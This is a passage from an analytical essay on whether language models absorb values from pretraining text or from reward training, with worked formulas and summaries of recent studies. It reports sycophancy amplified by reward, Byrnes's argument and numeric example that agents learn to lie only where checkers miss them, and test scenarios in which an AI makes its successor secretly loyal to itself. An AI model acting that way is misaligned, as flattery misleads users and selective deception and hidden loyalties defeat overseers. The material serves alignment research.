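Psychopathy is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether absorbing a culture requires social drives, because people with the condition grow up among the same norms as everyone else but feel little guilt or concern for others. They might fail to learn the norms, or they might learn them and not care.

James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders barely distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which would mean they lacked some moral knowledge. But his sample was small, and offenders have an incentive to tell a researcher that every rule is a moral one. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that reduced this incentive. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished the two kinds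 of wrong, though some individual traits within the score did.

Other work suggests that the difference lies more in spontaneous responses. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand caressing or hurting another. Brain regions that respond when a person is touched or hurt responded less in the offenders than in 26 other people. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the gap shrank considerably.

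These studies support the modest conclusion that people can know their society's norms well and still respond weakly to others' suffering. Byrnes goes further in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). He argues that the drive to feel liked or admired is innate, partly because it varies so much between people and seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He compares the drive to pain sensitivity, which also varies a good deal, and contrasts it with learned tricks like scratching an itch with one's fingernails, which nearly everyone uses.

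Variation between people doesn't settle whether the drive is innate, because people also differ greatly in learned skills, such as playing the piano. Byrnes has better arguments, for instance that small children crave respect even when it gains them nothing. His evidence that sociopaths lack the drive is also weak. It comes from the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal to pity, which Byrnes attributes to their pride not being hurt in the usual way. The studies of moral judgment and brain responses didn't measure the wish for approval, and a person can be both callous and vain. Byrnes also suggests that low bodily arousal weakens all the social rewards while leaving hunger and other drives at full strength, but he presents this as speculation, and it is still unconfirmed.

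The analogy between psychopaths and language models is also limited because psychopaths have ordinary appetites for money, comfort and excitement, and use their knowledge of norms to satisfy them. A base model has no inborn appetites, and it imitates the writing of people who mostly did have social drives. While a person without those drives may become exploitative, a base model is more likely to produce whatever fits the preceding text, including a convincing apology.

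### What a text-trained model can share with a child

Knowledge of norms is the clearest thing a text-trained model could share with a child. Psychopathy suggests that people can know norms while having little concern for others, and a model can get this knowledge from text, along with the concepts that Millidge thinks values are made of. A model could also share much of a child's outward conduct. It can pick up pointless conventions as readily as a 5-year-old, and many machine-written emails open with "I hope this email finds you well." It can object when a character in a story cheats at cards, because people in its training text object to cheating.

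Pretraining alone could not give a model a child's reasons for adopting one norm over another. As Byrnes points out, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, although they know what 40-year-olds think. When a teenager changes friends, the new friends' opinions start to matter, and the teenager's clothes, jokes and sense of what is shameful may all change within a year. A model can describe that change in detail, but during pretraining it does not adopt norms to win anyone's approval.

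The experiments don't settle whether a human child could absorb a culture without social motives. Social pressure increased copying in them, but children also copied strangers, unkind people and adults who had left the room. The difference between a text-trained model and a child is therefore clearer in what would make each adopt a new norm than in how each acquired its existing ones.

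## What each reading predicts about later empathy and approval rewards

Developers usually get a language model to adopt a new norm by rewarding it for following that norm. A formula describes the result of this training and shows how much comes from the reward and how much from the base model. The cultural, evolutionary and imitation readings disagree about what a base model is, so they also disagree about what would happen if a developer rewarded one for making people feel better.

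### The formula for reward training

Training for reward alone can produce nonsense. If the scoring system has a quirk, the model may end up answering everything with "bean bean bean", an example from Byrnes's essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). Developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They commonly measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

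Training then maximises the average reward minus the KL divergence divided by a number called beta. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the best possible result in this form:

new(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

- x is the prompt, and y is one possible reply.
- base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that reply to that prompt, and new(y | x) is the probability after training.
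- r(x, y) is the reward for the reply, a single number.
- β (beta) sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model. At zero, nothing changes.
- exp means raising e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets.
- Z(x) is the total of base × exp(β × r) over all possible replies. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The new probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(β × reward). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (That paper divides the reward by β, so a larger β there means the reward has less effect.) The formula covers both ratings from people and outcome reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that these differ only in where the reward comes from.

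### Help, flattery and indifference

Suppose a writer shows a chatbot a weak short story and asks what it thinks. The base model gives sincere help with probability 0.60, flattery with 0.10 and an indifferent reply with 0.30. A developer rewards replies that make the writer feel better, so help and flattery each get a reward of 1 and indifference gets 0. These numbers are invented, and β is 3.

Since exp(3) is about 20.09, the weight on help becomes 0.60 × 20.09, or 12.05. The weight on flattery becomes 2.01, and indifference stays at 0.30 because exp(0) is 1. Dividing each weight by their total, 14.36, gives the first row of the table. The other rows change the reward for flattery, the starting point or both.

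| Starting point | Reward for flattery | Help | Flattery | Indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Base model | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Even start, one-third each | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Even start, one-third each | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

In the first row, help is still six times as common as flattery, as it was in the base model, because the reward scores both equally and so doesn't change their ratio. When the two start out equally common, the same reward leaves them equally common.

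The penalty explains why the model doesn't help every time. Always helping would earn the full reward of 1 but lose 0.17 to the penalty, for a total of 0.83. The mixture in the first row earns 0.98 and loses 0.09, for a total of 0.89.

Flattery also rises from 10 to 14 per cent in that row, although the reward never scores it above help. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule that training makes a behaviour more common when the replies that show it have a higher average exp(β × r) than the replies that don't. Flattery earns the same reward as help and more than indifference, so it becomes more common. The gain is small if the base model rarely flatters. If it flattered once in 1,000 replies and helped in 699, a flattery reward of 1.5 would raise flattery to only about 6 in 1,000.

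When flattery earns more reward than help, a base model that prefers help only delays the point at which flattery overtakes it. At β = 3, the base model's sixfold preference for help is still just enough to keep help ahead. Flattery draws level at a β of about 3.6, and at 6 it makes up 77 per cent of replies. The same happens with a simpler method, in which software draws several replies from the base model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The software would keep a flattering reply 34 per cent of the time with four draws and 81 per cent with sixteen.

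### Rewarding a mood or rewarding a rating

Whether flattery earns 1 or 1.5 depends on what the developer measures. A reward modelled on sympathy reward would track how the writer feels, while one modelled on approval reward would track how the writer feels about the chatbot. Writers may well give higher ratings just after hearing that their story is brilliant than after hearing that the ending doesn't work. If the developer measured after a magazine had rejected the story, flattery would probably score lower on both measures.

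Rewarding a chatbot when its users are cheerful could lead it to steer them away from talking about their grief, just as sympathy reward can lead people to look away from suffering. The more heavily a developer penalised unhappiness, the stronger this incentive would be.

Approval reward has many bad effects in people too. Byrnes lists sugar-coating, lying, blame-avoidance and sycophancy in *Social drives 2*. One reader of the essay reported feeling almost no concern for other people's distress but a very strong wish to be liked. Byrnes suspected that the reader did feel concern but had lost the ability to notice it. One self-description can't settle whether Byrnes was right, but it shows why developers shouldn't expect a reward modelled on approval to produce sympathy as well.

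### Where the formula stops helping

Real training only approximates the formula, and developers sometimes change the starting point partway through. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, standard training with outcome reward stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty comes to outweigh the reward. One remedy is to replace the starting model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. If training followed the formula exactly, two rounds at β = 3 with this reset between them would equal one round at β = 6. In the example where flattery earns more reward than help, that would raise flattery from 42 per cent to 77 per cent.

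The even start is also an idealisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that penalising distance from a uniform starting point encourages random exploration, whereas penalising distance from a pretrained model preserves that model's behaviour. But an agent learning from scratch begins with random actions, not with help, flattery and indifference at one-third each, and it has to discover each behaviour before reward can strengthen it. If it finds flattery first, flattery gets a head start regardless of how the reward ranks the three behaviours.

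Most importantly for values, the formula treats each prompt separately. It gives the probabilities for replies about the short story, but it doesn't show how rewarding those replies will affect the way the model talks to a widow or a business rival. That depends on how the network generalises, which the readings can help predict.

### Selecting among norms already held

On the cultural reading, the model already knows a lot about comfort, tact and honesty before it is rewarded for making people feel better, so training selects among norms the model already has, as praise does for a child raised in a culture. Anthropic similarly describes post-training as promoting the Assistant's knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing its harmful or ineffective ones.

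If this is right, developers should need little reward. If a model already comforts people in 60 per cent of its replies and a developer wants 95 per cent, the formula requires β times the difference in reward to be about 2.5. If the model started at one reply in a million, the product would have to be about 17. The effect of the reward should also spread to related situations. In Millidge's account, praise for sharing also encourages lending because the child has learned that the two are related. In the same way, a model rewarded for consoling people who have lost jobs should become gentler with people who have lost parents, even if it is never graded on bereavement.

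Results should also depend on the pretraining text, because the same reward could strengthen different norms in different models. A model trained mostly on writing in which people treat frankness as a kindness might comfort the short story's writer by explaining how to fix it. A model trained on writing in which people value saving face might praise the opening and say nothing about the ending.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, since early in human history, approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment and have started the process by which norms pass from person to person. If so, reward may teach a child some norms in the first place, as well as select among them. A cultural reading that attributes all learning of norms to text would then underestimate what reward can do.

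### Reward as an upbringing

On the evolutionary reading, the base model is like a newborn and reward is its upbringing, so the history of rewards should determine what the model comes to value. Two base models given the same long course of rewards should end up with similar characters, much as children with different ancestors who grow up in the same town end up with similar accents. Copies of one base model should develop different characters if their rewards differ. The base model would mostly affect how quickly each of them learned.

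In the formula, this means expecting reward differences or β to be large enough that a sixfold starting advantage soon stops mattering. That expectation fits behaviours that earn different rewards, but if help and flattery always earn the same reward, no amount of training will bring together two models that start with different ratios of the two. Defenders of the evolutionary reading would have to reply that an upbringing contains enough varied situations to break most ties. For example, flattering a friend about their stories may earn as much approval as honesty this week, but less once magazines start rejecting the stories.

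Karpathy's argument for the evolutionary reading is about abilities, and it is hard to extend to values because the base model lacks innate drives. A consistent version of the view would therefore predict that social reward has to both supply something like a drive and teach the model what satisfies it. The details of the reward would then matter even more than the details of a child's upbringing do.

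### Copied kindness that outcome reward dilutes

Byrnes expects social reward to raise the share of some copied behaviours, as in the first row of the table. In his dilution argument, reward also leaves the ratio of lasting to treacherous kindness unchanged, because raters can't tell the two apart. The imitation reading differs from the others in what it predicts will happen when developers add outcome reward.

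The short-story chatbot is another example. After the social reward, its mix is 84 per cent help and 14 per cent flattery. Suppose the company then adds a reward for renewed subscriptions, in which flattery earns 1, help 0.5 and indifference 0. At β = 3, help falls to 57 per cent and flattery rises to 43 per cent. Each round of this strength divides the ratio of help to flattery by about 4.5, so a second round cuts help to 23 per cent. If the company instead rewarded correct answers to maths problems, and flattery did not affect the score, the formula would predict no change in the ratio.

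Byrnes's argument therefore depends on whether ruthlessness is rewarded in many different tasks, and on whether a habit learned in those tasks carries over to conversation. He thinks both are likely. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he estimates that outcome reward might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information a model gets from training, even if it used half the computation. He thinks this small amount has already caused obvious problems, and he considers that a bad sign for models that get more outcome reward.

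One reader objected that the amount of information a model learns is a poor guide to its values, because most of it is trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, while a change in the model's goals might require very little information and matter far more. Byrnes broadly agreed, but he replied that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, it can act on the same expectation. The exchange doesn't change the direction of his prediction, but it makes the 0.01 per cent figure less reassuring.

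The imitation reading also predicts that a model's failures will resemble human ones. According to Byrnes, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot had no reinforcement learning and misbehaved in a very human way. Failures that come from outcome reward should look more like single-minded pursuit of a score.

### Behaving well and being seen to behave well

The ratio of help to flattery matters partly because a grader may be unable to tell them apart. Byrnes makes a more general claim about behaviour-based reward, which depends only on an agent's outward actions and their effects. Rewards based on human feedback are behaviour-based because they depend only on the text the model produces.

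In *6 reasons*, Byrnes considers a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot seems to be following the rules. Byrnes argues that the robot would learn something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules", not pride in following them. The owner can reward only the rule-following they notice, so punishing the robot for lying produces the same reward signal as punishing it for getting caught.

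In an invented example, an agent has 100 chances to lie, and a checker would catch 90 of the lies. A lie earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught, while honesty earns 0. Lying every time averages −0.8 per chance, but lying only in the ten cases the checker would miss averages 0.1. Better checking shrinks this advantage over honesty but doesn't remove it, as long as the agent can recognise the remaining cases the checker would miss.

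Byrnes doubts that training's preference for simple solutions would make an agent learn "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out". Agents already learn exceptions of this sort, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could decide between the two rules if they earned equal reward, but imperfect checking means they don't. He also thinks setting traps for the agent wouldn't fix this, just as a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot empties the guardhouse and a bus is waiting outside.

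Byrnes's argument applies less directly to today's chatbots. He says that training on human feedback obviously hasn't made them want to seize power, partly because developers limit how far it can change the weights. The prediction is clearest for an agent learning from scratch, which starts without any honesty copied from human text.

### A reward that responds to thoughts

People also get approval by behaving well where others can see. Byrnes's explanation for why they don't all end up like the robot is that human approval reward responds to thoughts as well as behaviour. Suppose a cashier alone in a shop finds a £20 note that a customer has left on the counter. Before the cashier does anything, it is slightly unpleasant to imagine what a good friend would think of keeping the note, and slightly pleasant to imagine running after the customer. The cashier's own reward system can respond to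 these thoughts even though the friend can't see them.

Byrnes suggests that people imagine how others see them perhaps 10,000 times a day, and get a small reward each time they like what they imagine. He calls the resulting feeling pride. People can feel it about their motives as well as their actions. In a circle that admires reading, someone may come to see the wish to read as their true self and the wish to go for a walk as mere restlessness. On this account, approval reward affects what people want to want, which the owner with the hidden button cannot influence.

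In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes asks whether approval reward still works when a person is sure that nobody will ever find out. He thinks it has at least a small effect in the short term, just as knowing that a giant spider can't escape the sealed box you are sitting on doesn't immediately make you calm. But he expects people to be more willing to break norms when they are confident they won't be caught, so approval reward is a modest protection in these cases, and it may weaken with experience.

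Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) draw a similar distinction. Following Adam Smith, they argue that someone who cared only about reputation would be motivated only to appear to follow norms. They describe a second motive, a "sense of should", which leads people to meet others' expectations without hoping for any reward, social or otherwise. This supports Byrnes's contrast between being good and seeming good, but not his explanation that both come from one innate signal, because a feeling of obligation that needs no hope of approval could have a separate source.

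Byrnes says nobody knows how to build anything like approval reward, and that an agent won't have it unless programmers put it there. Scoring a model's written reasoning wouldn't be enough to base a reward on its thoughts, because a model can learn to write reasoning for a grader just as it learns to write answers. A reward that does depend on an agent's inner states isn't necessarily safe either. For example, a curiosity reward depends on what the agent already expects, not just on its behaviour, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. He also admits that he hasn't fully explained why his pessimistic argument fails for humans.

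### Drives before culture, text before reward

Rewards come before cultural knowledge in human development and after it in model training. With the innate drives that Byrnes describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a baby can enjoy a smile long before it knows what its family admires. A model has already read about many families when it receives its first reward.

Learning concepts before receiving rewards gives the model an advantage, because a reward for consoling people can immediately strengthen a rich concept of consolation that a child takes years to form. But the pretraining text also describes flatterers, exam cheats and employees who work hard only when the manager is in the room. A two-year-old praised for sharing a toy probably doesn't yet have the idea of sharing to get praise, whereas a model rewarded for a kind reply already has concepts of both kindness and pleasing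 the grader. If the two score equally, the pretraining text determines how much the reward strengthens each.

A parent's praise changes a child because an innate drive turns it into reward inside the child's brain, whereas a developer's score changes the model's weights directly. The developer therefore fills the role of both the genes and the parent, and has to decide what counts as reward. Comparing this training to praise, as in the cultural reading, or to an upbringing, as in the evolutionary reading, tends to hide that decision.

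The order also affects timing. A person's drives keep producing reward for life, so approval can correct someone at 50 as well as at five, whereas a model's training usually stops before most people use it.

### Four tests

The predictions lead to experiments that vary the base model, the reward, the presence of a grader or the amount of outcome reward.

| What researchers vary | Cultural reading | Evolutionary reading | Imitation reading |
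| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The base model, with the same social reward | Results differ with the text | Results converge as reward accumulates | Results differ with the behaviour each model copied |
| The social reward, on one base model | A small reward brings out different norms from the same culture | Characters grow apart as the rewards do | The mix of copied behaviours changes |
| Whether reward continues or anyone is watching | Norms hold, as they do for a well-raised person | Lasting habits, if the upbringing was long enough | The model acts as people in the text do when alone, until strong behaviour-based reward teaches it to notice the grader |
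| The amount of outcome reward | Norms mostly hold unless the tasks reward breaking them | New experience partly replaces the old | Kindness fades as outcome reward grows |

Training different base models with the same reward tests the evolutionary reading against the other two, which make similar predictions for this test. The amount of training has to vary as well, because a difference that remains after a little training might disappear after more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found lasting differences between networks that had learned to score replies from identical preference data. Chatbots trained on such scores could therefore inherit biases from the scoring network's pretraining as well as from their own.

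Training copies of one base model with different rewards shows how much reward alone can change behaviour. Researchers should include rewards that give the same scores on every training example but different scores elsewhere. For instance, one might score whether a user's problem is solved and the other whether the user says it is. If the copies behave differently only where their scores differed, the reward is working much as the formula describes. If a few examples change a model's behaviour in situations nobody scored, that would favour the cultural reading's claim that reward attaches to whole concepts.

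To test whether a chatbot's behaviour depends on reward, researchers can compare conversations in which it has reason to think someone will grade it with conversations in which it doesn't. Just ending training would reveal little, because a chatbot with fixed weights will behave in much the same way the next day. If an agent keeps learning, researchers can switch the reward off and see how long the behaviour lasts. Byrnes's robot should start breaking rules as soon as it can tell that the button no longer works.

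Adding outcome reward is the best way to tell the imitation reading from the cultural one. Marks and colleagues list as an open question whether more reinforcement learning will make models less like the human characters they learned from text. An experiment would need one group of models trained on tasks where kindness lowers the score, and a comparison group given the same amount of training on tasks where kindness doesn't affect it. Giving the outcome reward first in some runs would also help. The formula multiplies the two rewards, so their order shouldn't matter. If kindness survived better when its reward came last, the cause would have to be something in how real networks learn.

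## How far the starting model shapes the values that reward training produces

Training different models on the same preferences can show how much of a model's character survives reward. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's replies during training. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further on pairs of better and worse replies, so it starts with whatever the language model had already learned.

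### "Freedom" and "love"

The researchers first examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded the score each model gave every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Then they compared how the models ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list concerns agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and includes "freedom" and "success". The other concerns communion, or ties to other people, and includes "love" and "family".

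Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests a preference and not just a habit of using certain words. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random pick from the higher group would be higher than a random pick from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

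Still, both families favoured communion words over agency words in their ten top-scoring answers. On average, Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. The results for word lists on five moral themes were less clear. Words about care showed the expected reversal, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst.

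Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the underlying language models and found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns. It appeared in the instruction-tuned versions, which have had some post-training, and also in the pretrained versions.

They also used the reward-training formula in reverse, to find the reward that would turn one model into another. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5 per cent of the time and Llama 40 per cent (invented numbers). The ratio is 8 and its logarithm is 2.08, so at β = 3 the implied reward is 0.69, plus a constant shared by every answer. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios without affecting replies, so the researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. With this weighting, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of about 85,500 tokens for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2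 3B, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten reward models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model had come to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model had come to score "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

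They then used a second dataset and varied its size from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank with more data, but offsetting it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, and may preserve its leanings too.

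These results count against a strong evolutionary reading, on which the starting model affects only how fast it learns. They fit a weaker version better, because the models did converge as the data increased. Part of the explanation may be that ordinary preference data rarely bear on the values that differ between the models. For example, a rater's preference for the clearer of two recipes does not train a reward model to rank love above freedom.

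The experiment tested one-word answers from scoring networks, not how chatbots behave. The split between Llama and Gemma already appears in the pretrained models, so it arose before post-training. But their training text may not have caused it, because the models also differ in size, architecture, training methods, and how they divide text into tokens.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the replies themselves. Most of the team work at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They used a mathematical model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight remarks, such as "terrible" and "not amazing", and each remark has a utility:

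U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

- U_inf, the informational part, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating from the remark.
- U_soc, the social part, is the average rating the listener would infer, since a higher one is nicer to hear.
- U_pre, the presentational part, is higher when the remark makes the speaker appear to strike the intended balance between information and kindness. A number called φ (phi) describes that balance, from 0 for all kindness to 1 for all information.
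- The three ω (omega) values are the weights the speaker puts on each part.

The probability of a remark is proportional to exp(α × U), where α (alpha) sets how strictly the speaker follows the utilities. Suppose a listener who hears "terrible" picks the true rating with probability 0.8 and guesses 1.2 stars on average, while a listener who hears "not amazing" picks the true rating with probability 0.3 and guesses 2.2 stars on average (invented numbers again). A speaker who cares only about information gets a utility of −0.22 from "terrible" and −1.20 from "not amazing", and will usually choose "terrible". If the speaker puts half the weight on information, half on kindness and none on presentation, the utilities are 0.49 and 0.50, so the speaker is almost indifferent. The researchers instead inferred the weights from the remarks that a language model chose.

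Researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two feedback datasets, with each of two algorithms, and estimated how much weight the models put on values such as information and kindness as training went on. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and more on kindness when trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. But on either dataset, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and their overall value profiles did not converge.

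One number, φ, did converge near 0.7 for both models on both datasets when they were trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores new replies from the model. With DPO, which learns directly from pairs of replies, Qwen's φ went almost to 1, while Llama's stayed more balanced. This gives some support to the evolutionary reading and suggests that the training method can affect how much of the starting point survives.

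Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or the algorithm. Their experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining data from the other differences between Qwen and Llama, including the post-training both had already received. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a related result for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. The biases still grouped mainly by pretraining after instruction datasets were swapped between models.

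Such inherited leanings are easy to override for the length of a conversation. Murthy and Qian (2025) report in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a plain-language account of the Kempner study, that commercial chatbots often favour information over kindness by default. Telling them to make someone feel good shifts how they weigh these values more than the same instruction does for a person, and produces a pattern that resembles flattery. This is easier to understand if the model has learned to write like many different kinds of people than if it has one fixed temperament.

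### Moral judgments in base models

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for moral judgment before any post-training. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no human labels:

1. The algorithm randomly marks a few claims true or false. One claim might be "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."
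2. It proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for one it has already marked.
3. It resolves contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true.
4. It measures how well the base model can predict each label from all the others. If the total score rises, it keeps the change. It sometimes keeps a worse one too, to avoid getting stuck.

The labels should reflect whichever idea makes each label easiest to predict from the others. For 2,024 everyday moral questions from a collection called Norm Bank, that idea was close to ordinary people's moral judgment. The labels matched people's answers at least 81 per cent of the time for all four base models. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model did barely better than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored about 75 per cent.

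Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the kind of question. For the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 67 to 96 per cent. On utilitarian questions, about which of two experiences is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 49 to 60 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, whose accuracy on moral claims was 71 to 75 per cent, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

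A test of social bias is harder to interpret. Base models failed on 12 per cent of statements about the rights of different groups, their chatbot versions on 10 per cent, and models using the new method on 4 per cent. But the test marks a model as failing if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to defend themselves when accused of a crime, and that denial may be accurate. All the models failed less often when the statement said that people *should* have the right.

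*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models. In every one, text about each of five moral themes produced different activity from text about ordinary social norms, though some of the differences were small.

A base model has more moral knowledge than any newborn, as we would expect on both the cultural and imitation readings. But it can know norms without being inclined to follow them.

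### Changing the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) largely separated the effect of the training text from the effect of the model family. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one model's training text and behaving well in the other's.

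The researchers then presented 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
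| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models, which differed only in their training text, then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The difference in text still affected their behaviour afterwards. On the scenarios the documents covered, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

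This is the clearest result for the first of the four tests. It favours the cultural and imitation readings but can't distinguish between them, because the model could be copying the AIs in the documents or could have learned what people expect of an AI. The post-training also put little pressure on the model to change, since the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, rather than deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use outcome reward.

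After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This is surprising, because a model that simply copied its training documents would choose the bad action more often. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress that behaviour. Similarly, a child who knows what cheating is will understand more quickly what a teacher is forbidding.

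Models trained only on old writing could provide a more dramatic comparison. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a twin with the same design trained on the modern web. They compared the twins' knowledge and skills but not their values. They post-trained talkie on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, then had a modern Claude model judge its answers. They say this AI feedback inevitably made talkie less true to its period, and a smaller version talked in lists after receiving it.

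Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to limit this problem by using only vocabulary from historical documents in their post-training answers. *ProgressGym* (2024) comes closer to the design the first test needs. It further trained separate versions of Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries, then gave them all the same instruction data, chosen to convey no moral preferences. But every version started as a modern model, so even the thirteenth-century one had already been trained on web text.

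Old text contains the prejudices of its time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish writing from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one produced an antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper. A larger one continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice. These are single samples, and they don't show how much reward training it would take to change what the models write.

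### When later training contradicts the text

Values learned from text can be fragile when later examples conflict with them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. The clerks follow an egalitarian charter in one version of the documents and maximise profit in the other. The researchers then trained both resulting models on 8,192 worked examples in which the two principles lead to the same choice of crew.

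When the principles later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with cases that favoured the other principle, those rates fell to 13 and 46 per cent. But in conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without contradictory examples. In a version of the experiment with Gemma 4, the charter model was 34 percentage points more likely than a comparison model to follow the charter after training on worked examples. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models tended to choose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

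This is the best evidence here for the evolutionary reading, since later training largely determined what the models did. Yet 164 examples is very little training to compare with an upbringing. A model that changes so quickly could probably already choose the cheapest crew, as one would expect if training selects among behaviours learned from text. The charter is also fictional, and 190 million tokens is a tiny amount compared with everything people have written about honesty or cruelty. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

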